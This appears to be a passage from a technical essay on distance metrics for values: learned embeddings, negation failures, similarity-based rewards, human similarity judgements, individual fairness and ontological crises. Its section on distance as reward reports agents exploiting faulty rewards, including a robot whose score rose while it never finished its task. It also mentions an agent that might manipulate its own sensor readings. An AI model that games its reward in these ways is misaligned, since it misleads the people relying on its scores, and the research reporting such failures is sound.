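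The results were tested against new human judgements at three levels. Some triplets mixed broadly different categories, some stayed within one category, and some tested whether a model could find the boundary between two categories. The ranges below cover the different models.

| Type of triplet | Accuracy before tuning | After tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
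| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can score above the human figure because the majority's choice counts as correct, and individual people often choose differently. Before tuning, the weakest model scored barely above the one-in-three rate of guessing on broad categories. In one untuned model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they share textures, colours and backgrounds. After tuning, lizards were close to other animals. The tuned models also did better in 32 of 40 tests of classifying images from a single example of each class.

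The result depends on the tuning method. In earlier work, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that naively fitting a network to human similarity judgements damaged its fine distinctions and made it worse at other tasks. To avoid this, they had to change the large-scale arrangement while preserving the local one.

This is good evidence that a learned distance can match human perception and human categories. Many values follow categories, so such a distance probably helps with some utilities. Someone who cares about animals and not about fruit is better off with a metric that places lizards far from fruit. But even a perfect match to human eyesight would not help the owner of the three kitchens, because the safe kitchen and the one with the gas on look almost the same.

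### Different distances from the same predictions

Another problem is that a network's predictions don't always determine its distances. For example, a film service might give each film and each viewer two numbers, and predict a viewer's interest by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Multiplying every film's second number by 3 and dividing every viewer's second number by 3 can change the distances between films without changing any prediction.

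| First film | Second film | Viewer | Predicted interest | Cosine similarity of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1/3) | (1, −1/3) | (2, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The films are nearly alike in one version and nearly opposite in another. Euclidean distance has the same problem, with values of 2, 2/3 and 6.

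*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind used for recommendations, which learn a list of numbers for each viewer and each film. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps these numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the combined predictions, the paper proves that the viewers' numbers can be rescaled in each dimension, and the films' numbers rescaled inversely, without changing how well the model fits the data. The cosine similarities are therefore arbitrary. In one special case, a rescaling gives every pair of different films a cosine similarity of zero, which is the discrete metric again, without changing any prediction. If the penalty applies separately to the viewers' and the films' numbers, the similarities are unique.

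In a simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items that fell into five known groups, different reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were alike.

The proof covers linear models only. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, because different layers often have different penalties, but they don't show this. They also suggest training directly on cosine similarity, as CLIP's developers did, which removes this particular freedom. Training this way makes the distance well defined but not necessarily right. They leave open whether the unique similarities in their second case are the best ones.

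Quirks of the training data can distort learned distances too. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosine similarities from the language model BERT with human judgements. They found that BERT's embeddings make frequent words look less similar than people think they are, and traced the effect to how often words occur in the training data. A ground metric based on these distances would penalize mistaking one common word for another more heavily, for reasons unrelated to what the words mean.

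### Opposite sentences close together

Distances between text embeddings fail most clearly on negation. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" contradict each other but have very similar embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to training on surrounding context, since a sentence and its negation tend to appear in similar passages. Words with opposite meanings have the same problem.

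*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long official sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

The same pattern appears in wider tests. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examined CLAP and WAVE-7B, two models that let people search sound recordings by typing a description. For each negated query, it measured how close the query was to its affirmative version and to a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The affirmative version was slightly closer, despite having the opposite meaning. Its closeness to the query was 1.07 times the paraphrase's in CLAP and 1.05 times in WAVE-7B. In WAVE-7B, switching between the presence and absence of a sound changed the embedding only 12% as much as switching to a different sound. These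 errors also affected how the models ranked recordings.

The networks keep some of the information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied CLIP-style models and found that adding "not" shifts the embedding by about 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction. The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The paper concludes that the embedding records the negation and that the failure comes from comparing embeddings by similarity. This is the tomato case with a small b, where the difference has shrunk but a later step could enlarge it.

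How much to enlarge the distance between a sentence and its negation depends on the sentence. For the owner of the kitchen, "The gas is on" and "The gas is not on" should be far apart, while "The radio is on" and "The radio is not on" can stay close. Stretching the space by a single factor along the "not" direction treats both pairs alike, so whoever sets that factor still has to decide what matters.

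### Do good models end up with the same distances?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on the same distances. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the hypothesis this way: images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, and models approach a shared representation of its statistical structure as they grow and improve. If every good network arrived at the same distances, it would be harder to call them accidents of training, and they would be a natural candidate for a metric that depends on the world and not on anyone's preferences.

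To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give images to the first and their captions to the second, then check whether images that are close in the vision model have captions that are close in the language model. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two flaws in the usual scores for this agreement in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Models with longer embeddings get higher scores even when the data are unrelated. Deeper models do too, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a good match.

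Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions and measuring the score that chance alone produces, then retested 204 pairs of models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its score on linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score that checks only whether the two models pick the same ten nearest neighbours for each item, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As language models improved, the pairs agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

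*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that the important contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. Its global test connects all the items by the shortest possible network of links and checks whether two models use the same links. Larger models agreed more on these links too. The paper then gives less credit to a shared neighbour or link when the models disagree about the distance. In the strictest setting below, a 1% disagreement cuts the credit to about 37%.

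| Disagreement that cuts the credit to about 37% | Neighbour score that remained | Link score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.7 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| About 10% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| About 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, as You and colleagues acknowledge. But the advantage of larger models also faded, which is more informative because it suggests that these models aren't settling on common distances.

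The value-loss bound depends on the distances themselves, so agreement about neighbours isn't enough. Suppose two networks both place the safe kitchen at distance 1 from the rearranged one. The first network places the kitchen with the gas on at distance 2 from each of them, and the second places it at distance 100. Both networks rank the distances in the same order. But if the owner loses 100 in value from the gas and 1 from the rearrangement, the owner's value function has a Lipschitz constant of 50 under the first network and 1 under the second.

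It is also unclear whether the agreement between models comes from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA similarity score of 0.864 against 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics. The untrained score may be partly inflated, since Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can be high by chance. But shared training can make models converge. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tuned several models on the same teacher's judgements, the models became much more similar because they had all learned from the same people's answers.

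Different models can also make the same mistake. CLAP and WAVE-7B belong to different model families, and both place a description near its negation. If all networks learned from context in this way, they would all place "The gas is on" very close to "The gas is not on", and their agreement would give the owner no more reason to accept the metric.

If all neural networks converged on the same distances, the choice of metric would be less arbitrary, since nobody could get a more convenient one by switching networks. If those distances followed the structure of the world, they would also be independent of preferences, though no more even-handed than a metric built on natural properties. But models trained on captions and books learn mostly from what people chose to write about, so their shared distances would partly reflect human interests. This is probably an advantage for anyone who wants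 a metric that protects human values, but such a metric would not be neutral.

### When the distance becomes the reward

Some systems use a learned distance as the agent's objective. The designer embeds a goal, either a picture or a sentence, and rewards the agent for reaching states whose embeddings are close to it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) gives the usual formula, where the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the agent's current observation and the goal. Errors in the distances therefore become errors in what the agent pursues.

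The approach has had successes. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot arm receives a photograph of the goal. A model predicts the embedding that each of many possible action sequences would produce. The robot picks the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to that of the photograph, carries out the first action, and plans again. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the model trained on over a million hours of internet video and only 62 hours of robot data. It could handle objects with an arm that had supplied none of the data, and without any reward designed for the task. Each action took about 16 seconds to plan, compared with about 4 minutes for a method that generates video of the future.

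Text goals have worked too. *Code as Reward* (2024) describes MineCLIP, a version of CLIP tuned on thousands of hours of Minecraft videos, which guided an agent in tasks such as "collect wood". *Reward-Zero* (2026) added CLIP similarity to hand-written rewards for simulated robot tasks, and agents learned faster and succeeded more often. In a separate test of whether the signal rises as a task nears completion, the similarity signal scored 72%. The similarity supplemented rewards that people had already designed, which is much easier than serving as the whole reward.

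Distances in off-the-shelf embeddings often fail when used as the whole reward. *VIP* (2022) reports that existing visual representations did not produce effective rewards when used to measure distance to a goal image, though they encoded images well for other purposes. To check whether prediction errors were to blame, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) used real observations in place of predicted ones and measured how closely embedding distance followed the robot hand's actual distance from its goal. Competing models still did worse than the paper's own, so prediction errors alone couldn't explain their failures, and their distances were poor measures of progress.

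Researchers have responded by training networks to make distance reflect progress towards a goal. VIP does this with videos of people, treating each video as an attempt to reach a goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) makes the link to value more explicit. It notes that the usual embedding distance has many local minima, places where every small move seems to lead away from the goal. It therefore starts with a value function for reaching the goal and trains the network so that distance equals the negative of that function.

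The value function in that case measures how quickly the agent can reach the goal. A robot that gets a photograph of a tidy kitchen will correctly prefer quick ways of making the kitchen look like the photograph. If it knocks the gas knob on the way, the distance to the goal and the reward hardly change. Text goals add the problem with negation. If a goal and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.98, their unit vectors are 0.2 apart, so the rewards for the two goals can differ by at most 0.2 in any state, on a scale from −1 to 1.

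Training an agent on a reward also makes the reward's errors worse, because the agent looks for high-reward states, including those where the reward is wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that reward models based on vision and language gave high scores to behaviour that didn't match the instruction. In simulated tests on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents given such false rewards learned more slowly than agents given no instruction-following reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot nut-fitting task in which a general vision-language model judged success directly, without an embedding distance. The agent's score rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

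## Can people supply the metric by judging which cases are similar?

A designer who doesn't trust a network's distances can ask people which things are alike. Vision models tuned on human judgements of photographs matched people well. But a ground metric for decisions may have to cover loan applicants or a robot's movements, and its distances have to obey the rules for a metric, which people's judgements of similarity often break.

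### Similarity depends on the question

In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Israeli students to compare 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the second group seeing the countries in the opposite order. On average, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round.

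The same thing happened when people confused letters. Tversky and a colleague flashed pairs of letters for about a millisecond each and asked whether they were the same. People mistook F for E when E was the standard more often than they mistook E for F when F was the standard. Over 19 pairs in which one letter contained the other, the error rate was 17.1% when the containing letter was the standard and 12.4% when the contained letter was.

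Tversky explained this with a formula that treats things as sets of features:

similarity of a to b = θ · (weight of shared features) − α · (weight of features only a has) − β · (weight of features only b has).

People focus on the subject of a comparison, so its own features count for more and α is larger than β. If θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, and the shared features weigh 5, North Korea's own features 1 and China's own features 4, then the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4. The similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6. If someone asks how similar the two are to each other, neither is the subject, so α and β should be equal and the asymmetry disappears. With θ = 0 and α = β = 1, the formula gives the negative of the total weight of the features on which two things differ. That total is the weighted distance that reproduced both kitchen metrics.

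Violations of the triangle inequality are harder to repair. In an example Tversky adapted from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to the Russia of 1977 because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose someone puts the two similar pairs 1 apart and the dissimilar pair 10 apart. Replacing each distance with the length of the shortest chain, as for any table of limits, cuts the 10 to 2. The repaired metric then protects only people whose utilities for Jamaica and Russia are within 2 of each other. The judgements clash because one is about geography and another about politics. A metric that protects people who care about either has to put Jamaica far from Cuba, even though people judged them similar.

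Adding other objects to a comparison can also change how alike two objects seem. An elicited distance therefore depends on the question asked and the alternatives presented, as well as on the two objects compared.

### Distance as a chance of sharing consequences

Some similarity judgements may already reflect what matters to the judge. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, by Shepard and Kannappan, outlines a theory to this effect that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. The theory explains how an animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus responds to others. Multidimensional scaling arranges stimuli in a space so that those an animal treats alike lie close together. In this space, the response falls off roughly exponentially with distance from the original stimulus.

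Shepard's derivation starts with an animal that finds one plant edible. The plant belongs to some natural kind whose members are all edible. The kind occupies a region of the animal's psychological space, but the animal doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. The chance that a second plant is edible is the chance that a region containing the first plant also contains the second.

In one dimension, a region is an interval. The chance that an interval of length s covers the first plant is proportional to s. If the second plant is a distance d away, the chance of covering both is proportional to s − d, or zero if d is larger than s. Suppose lengths of 2 and 6 are equally common. At d = 1, the chance that the plants share a region is (1 + 5)/(2 + 6) = 0.75. It is 0.5 at d = 2, 0.25 at d = 4 and 0 at d = 6, so the curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly. If the lengths follow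 an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance is exactly e^(−λd). The exponential distribution has the maximum entropy for a given average length, so using it assumes the least about the size of kinds. Shepard found that other reasonable assumptions give nearly the same curve.

In such a space, the closer two stimuli are, the more likely they are to share a consequence. Shepard argued that natural selection shaped the map from physical stimuli to this space so that regions for natural kinds are not, on average, stretched or squashed in any particular direction. If so, what mattered to an animal's ancestors is built into its sense of similarity.

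Learning may adjust the distances too. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network with 20 stimuli on a line, like a row of musical pitches. They rewarded ten different responses in turn, always for the same five neighbouring stimuli. When they then trained a new response on one of the five, it spread less readily to stimuli outside the group. In effect, the distances had grown where the reward changed, though much more slowly than the network learned the responses. The simulation shows how perception could adapt to reward, but it doesn't show that this happens in people.

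Even in Shepard's theory, distance depends on how often consequences differ, not on how much the difference matters. Suppose two mushrooms have the same consequence with probability 0.99, and otherwise one is deadly. Two apples have the same consequence with probability 0.5, and otherwise one is a little sweeter. With λ = 1, the distance is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 between the mushrooms and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 between the apples. The apples are about 69 times further apart, though confusing the mushrooms is far worse.

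### Similar people, similar treatment

Computer scientists have built a theory of fairness on a metric that somebody else has to supply. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a decision-maker should treat similar people similarly. A classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, such as a 0.9 chance of admission to a university and a 0.1 chance of rejection. The classifier is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

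D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, and D measures how differently the classifier treats them. Total variation distance is one choice for D. The condition is that the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, with people in place of outcomes and treatment in place of utility.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two university applicants with similar grades and test scores from the same school. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. The algorithm is unfair because this 0.2 gap in treatment is larger than the 0.01 distance between the applicants.

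As with utilities, the metric does not determine which direction is better. Dwork and colleagues point out that under the same metric for creditworthiness, one advertiser can target people with good credit and another can target people with poor credit. Each advertiser chooses the classifier that suits it best among those that treat similar people similarly.

Dwork and colleagues note that d doesn't strictly have to satisfy the triangle inequality. But their Lipschitz condition constrains treatment as if it did, because a chain of short distances limits how differently a classifier can treat the people at its two ends, just as it limits differences in utility. A careless judgement that two people are alike can therefore restrict how the classifier treats other pairs.

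The metric also determines how differently a classifier may treat whole groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that their fairness condition guarantees two groups nearly the same average treatment if and only if the earth mover's distance between the groups is small. If everyone in one group is 0.3 from everyone in the other, a fair classifier can accept one group at a rate up to 30 percentage points higher.

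Ideally, d would show who is truly similar for the task. Where nobody knows this, Dwork and colleagues want the best approximation society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they want it to be public and open to continual revision. They acknowledge that justifying access to the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework, but they note that lenders and universities already use metrics, openly or not, and argue for publishing them.

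### Asking experts which case is closer

People find it easier to say which of two cases is closer to a third than to put a number on a distance. Christina Ilvento's 2020 method therefore asks mostly comparative questions and only a few numerical ones. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, object that the numerical answers may be hard to get and that the method requires every comparative answer to be correct.

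Their own algorithm uses only questions of the form "is i more similar to j or to k?" and allows for mistakes. For example, a doctor might say which of two chest X-rays is more like a third in its evidence for pneumonia. Olson and colleagues assume that the chance of the answer "k" is

exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))).

If the squared distances to j and k are 2 and 1, the expert correctly picks k as closer 73% of the time. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, the expert does so only 52% of the time. The distance is a weighted combination of differences in people's recorded features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. It first uses the expert's answers to estimate the distances between all pairs of people, and finds weights that roughly reproduce those distances. Then it adjusts the weights step by step to make the answers more probable. Olson and colleagues prove that the result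 approaches the true weights as the number of people grows.

The algorithm uses experts' mistakes to set the scale of its distances. If experts never made any, doubling every distance would leave all their answers the same, and nobody could tell a strict metric from a lax one. The algorithm infers larger distances where experts answer more consistently. A more decisive panel would therefore produce larger distances, which allow a classifier to treat people more differently. But how sure experts are that two patients differ does not establish how differently a hospital should be allowed to treat them.

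A judge's answers can also be inconsistent with any distance. Suppose Ina and Jon went to the same school, Jon and Kim studied the same subject, and Kim and Ina did the same job. By attending to a different feature each time, a judge might say that Ina is more like Jon than like Kim, Jon is more like Kim than like Ina, and Kim is more like Ina than like Jon. Each pair would then have to be closer than the next, in a circle, which is impossible. The algorithm would treat this conflict as noise, though the judge may have had a good reason for every answer.

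Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated answers, without asking any people. For each dataset, they generated a random "true" metric and used their own formula to produce the answers. Some datasets were artificial, and others held real records on employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. For each artificial dataset of 120 people, they used half of all possible questions, or about 840,000 answers. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric and measured their fairness under the true one. The two scores differed by 0.14% to 0.60%. This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form from enough answers, but not that real experts' judgements have that form.

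### What the metric takes for granted

Fleisher raises four objections to individual fairness as a definition of fairness. The simplest is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants alike, and so does a court system that raises everyone's risk score by the same arbitrary amount. Both satisfy individual fairness, yet the people affected could rightly complain. A metric only limits differences in treatment, so it can't rule out treating everyone badly.

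Another objection is that averaging many people's answers cancels random errors but not prejudices that most of the judges share. Olson and colleagues' formula treats every error as random, so the algorithm would include a shared prejudice in what it outputs as the true metric. Fleisher therefore wants anyone who uses an elicited metric to check the results for groups as well.

Fleisher's third objection, that nobody can build a metric without first making moral judgements, is the most important one for ground metrics in general. In one example, two universities use algorithms to pick students who will succeed. The first university's algorithm has learned to prefer white applicants, who do better there partly because the university and the job market are racist. The second university has an affirmative action policy, and its algorithm adds points to black applicants' test scores, partly to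 correct for bias in the test. Each algorithm can meet the condition that similar applicants get similar treatment if someone writes a suitable metric that counts race. For the second university, such a metric would place a white applicant with a score of 1400 close to a black applicant with 1250. The concept of similarity doesn't explain why one use of race is acceptable and the other isn't. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about the rule that like cases deserve like treatment, since most disputes are about which cases are alike.

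The last objection is that some values may have no common measure. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and test scores, but Bridget has done charity work and Claire has won science competitions. An admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide between her and Bridget, although it clearly prefers the new Claire to the old one. Fleisher adds an ideal student, Alice, and argues that the old Claire and the new Claire must each be as far from Alice as Bridget is. But the new Claire must also be closer to Alice than the old one, and no distances can satisfy all three requirements.

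This is a problem for ranking people by their distance from an ideal, but a metric that only sets upper limits can avoid it. Suppose the committee accepts two ways of scoring applicants.

| Applicant | Score if community matters more | Score if achievement matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Bridget | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Claire | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Claire with 20 more points | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The two scoring rules disagree about how Bridget compares with either version of Claire, but both rank the new Claire above the old. If the distance between two applicants is the larger of their two score gaps, Bridget is 0.10 from the old Claire and 0.11 from the new one, and the two Claires are 0.01 apart. This distance is a valid metric, but it doesn't resolve the committee's indecision. Choosing which scoring rules are acceptable is also a moral judgement, so Fleisher's third objection still applies.

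### Passing the test while treating people badly

Even with a metric in place, a company may be able to get around it. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that under some metrics the condition excludes nothing. Suppose the records contain something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a full DNA sequence, and the metric is discrete, so any two people are a distance of 1 apart. Chances of admission can't differ by more than 1, so every classifier is individually fair, including one that rejects all black applicants. The discrete metric therefore gives no protection here, although its breadth made it attractive as a guarantee. Räz adds that the problem isn't limited to the discrete metric, but depends on how much weight a metric gives to features that tell individuals apart.

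A company can also exploit a reasonable metric. Suppose a fair algorithm gives job applicants scores from 0 to 1. The company leaves scores below 0.5 alone, replaces each score x from 0.5 to 0.6 with 1 − x, and subtracts 0.2 from every score above 0.6. An applicant who had 0.6 now has 0.4 and falls behind an applicant who still has 0.5. No gap between two scores has grown, so the new algorithm is still individually fair. If one group has more members between 0.5 and 0.6, the company has reversed the order of more applicants in that group. Räz recommends also requiring algorithms to preserve the order of scores where order matters, and combining individual fairness with checks on groups.

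One could reply to Räz's first result that a company would have to publish a metric that relies on fingerprints, and people could object. Räz accepts that making such choices explicit has some merit, but sees no reason to do so with a metric. Fleisher likewise accepts that a metric can usefully combine moral judgements that people have already made, and that a clear violation is evidence of unfairness. An objector can then dispute one distance without reconstructing the reasons behind thousands of decisions.

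People may not need to supply a complete metric either. Olson and colleagues describe work by Michael Kim and others that needs only a small number of distances, and work by Stephen Gillen and others that learns from an arbiter who points out unfair decisions. A panel could also agree on a few limits and leave the rest open. For example, it might decide only that two borrowers with the same income and repayment history must get the same chance of a loan wherever they live. This sets the distance between such borrowers to zero, even if the panel never agrees on how income compares with repayment history.

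### Similarity first, preference later

Robot designers have tried asking people about similarity before asking what they want. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues consider a robot that carries coffee to a table. Its owner sometimes wants the mug kept away from a laptop in case it spills, but when the mug holds only an espresso, the owner wants it near the laptop to leave the rest of the table clear. Distance from the laptop matters to both preferences, though in opposite ways. Because a metric measures how far apart outcomes are and not which is better, one set of similarity judgements can serve both.

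The method shows a person three robot movements and asks which two are most alike. The question doesn't make any one movement the subject of the comparison, so it should avoid Tversky's asymmetry. A network learns an embedding that puts the chosen two close together and the third further away. The person then says which movement is better in each of many pairs, and a second network uses these answers to learn a reward from the embedding.

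In simulations, the person's judgements depended on four features, such as the arm's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. For a simulated arm whose movements each took 2,037 numbers to describe, the method didn't beat the alternatives with 100 similarity questions. With 1,000, it predicted new preferences better than all of them, including embeddings learned from preference questions alone. Those embeddings often did worse than a random, untrained one, perhaps because they picked up patterns specific to the preferences they were trained on.

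Bobu and colleagues then asked ten people, most with a technical background, to answer 100 similarity questions each about a version with two features, the table and the laptop. The resulting embedding predicted the true features about twice as well as a random one, and rewards learned from it matched people's preferences better on average. It worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers it had not been trained on. The gains were much smaller than in simulation, and the researchers had told participants which two features mattered.

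Some participants struggled when one pair of movements matched in height above the table and another matched in distance from the laptop. To answer, they had to decide how much a difference in height counts relative to a difference in distance. Bobu and colleagues conclude that similarity questions may not be entirely free of preference. A poor answer matters less for the robot than for a fairness rule, because the reward network can later rescale any feature that the embedding has kept. In a fairness metric, the relative weight of the differences directly limits how differently a bank may treat two people.

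## Can values be carried to a new world model without a value-laden metric?

Human similarity judgements, like the other distances so far, compare outcomes within one description of the world. An agent that learns may replace that description, and its utility function then assigns numbers to outcomes that its new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case it can't tell which of the new states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what its world consists of.

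Designers could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world. Sensor readings are only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate them.

With a distance between new and old states, an agent could give each new state roughly the utility of the old states nearest to it. It is hard to get such a distance, or to do without one, before deciding what matters.

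### Matching states by how they behave

De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives each state y of the new model a probability distribution over the states x of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

U_new(y) = Σ φ(x | y) · U_old(x), summing over all old states x.

He also looks for a second map, from old states back to new ones. To score a pair of maps, he takes a state in the new model and an action, and predicts the next state in two ways. The first uses the new model directly. The second translates the state into the old model, predicts the next state there, and translates the result back. The score adds up how far the second prediction is from the first over all states and actions, then does the same with the two models swapped. It also adds the differences between the sensor readings that the two models predict. De Blanc measures each difference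 with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. A computer then adjusts both maps to make the total as small as it can.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the map the computer found. The last column applies the same map to a different agent, for whom each step to the right is worth 1.

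| New location | Matching old location | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if every step right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

De Blanc's agent still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct. The second agent's result is odder, because the two middle steps are now worth half as much as the steps at the ends, though nothing about the corridor makes them less valuable.

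The method can also reverse an agent's values, because De Blanc requires it to use only the structure of the models and not the names of the states. Suppose a jeweller's robot has an old model with two states, one in which the ring in a box is the original and one in which it is a copy. The robot's sensors can't tell the two apart, and none of its actions turns one into the other. Its new model describes the same two possibilities in terms of atoms. Matching the original with the original gives a perfect score of zero, but so does matching the original with the copy. If the owner values the original at 10 and the copy at 0, the second match gives the copy 10 and the original 0.

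When a new model is finer than the old one, the old utilities may not determine the new ones. Suppose the old model divides a 10-metre path into ten stretches with utilities from 0 to 9, and the new model divides it into a hundred. If each short stretch takes the utility of the long one that contains it, utility stays flat for a metre and then jumps by 1. Neighbouring short stretches are 0.1 metres apart, so the Lipschitz constant is 10, while a steady rise of 1 per metre would have a constant of 1. Someone walking towards the end of the path probably wants the steady rise. But if the model described water levels behind a dam instead of positions on a path, a jump may be correct. The old model doesn't distinguish positions within a stretch, so it can't determine which is right.

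De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models, and his search found several local optima.

### An abstraction with a stated error

A more common reason to change models is to replace a detailed one with a simpler one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define how wrong the simpler model may be. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, and an intervention replaces some of the equations with fixed values. A context is a setting of the background variables that the model doesn't explain. The definition works as follows:

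1. Choose a map τ that turns every state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one.
2. List the interventions to consider in the detailed model. The map τ determines which coarse intervention each one corresponds to.
3. For one intervention and one context, run the detailed model and apply τ to the result.
4. Run the coarse model with the corresponding intervention and context.
5. Measure the distance between the two coarse states with a metric on the coarse model's states.
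6. Average this distance over contexts, weighted by probability, and find the intervention with the largest average.

If the largest average is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction of the detailed one with error α. Step 4 requires pairing the contexts of the two models, and the definition uses the pairing that makes the error smallest. If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact.

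Suppose a greenhouse has 50 seedlings in each half. In either half, all 50 survive at 20 degrees, and 40 survive at 10 or 30 degrees. A coarse model records only the average temperature and the total number of survivors. The grower can set the whole greenhouse to one temperature, but a faulty heater sometimes leaves the left half at 10 degrees and the right half at 30.

| Left | Right | True survivors | Average temperature | Predicted survivors | Error |
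|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

If distance is the difference in average temperature plus the difference in survivors, the error α is 20, entirely because of the faulty heater. Beckers and colleagues note, in the same kind of case, that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't usually mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. They therefore also let the modeller specify the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If the heater fails in 1% of attempts to set the temperature to 20 degrees, the expected error is 0.2.

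These errors depend on the metric in step 5. An engineer who cares about average temperature and gives survivors a weight of zero would find no error in any row. Beckers and colleagues make the same point with five variables, two of which might be a person's gender and height. They take the distance to be the square root of a weighted sum of squared differences, where the weights represent "the importance (to the researcher)" of each variable. One researcher may give gender a weight of 0, and another may give height a weight of 0. Because researchers differ in this way, the definition leaves the choice of metric open. (A weight of zero also turns the metric into a pseudometric.)

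Once someone has chosen the metric, the error α limits how far the coarse model's expected utility can be from the true one. Suppose the utility on coarse states has Lipschitz constant L. For a given intervention, the two routes lead in each context to two coarse states whose utilities differ by at most L times the distance between them. Averaged over contexts, the expected utilities differ by at most L · α. This is the value-loss bound again, with the contexts determining which probability moves where. If the grower values each seedling at 2, then L = 2, and with an error of 0.2 the coarse model can misjudge an intervention by at most 0.4. For setting 20 degrees, the model predicts a utility of 200 and the true expected utility is 199.6, so the difference equals the bound.

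The bound covers only utilities that depend on the coarse state. Suppose the grower also keeps a prized orchid that dies at 10 degrees in the left half, and τ leaves the orchid out. The coarse model could then have zero error and still fail to predict the orchid's death. Choosing τ sets the distance between any detailed states it merges to zero, so the choice is already a judgement about what doesn't matter.

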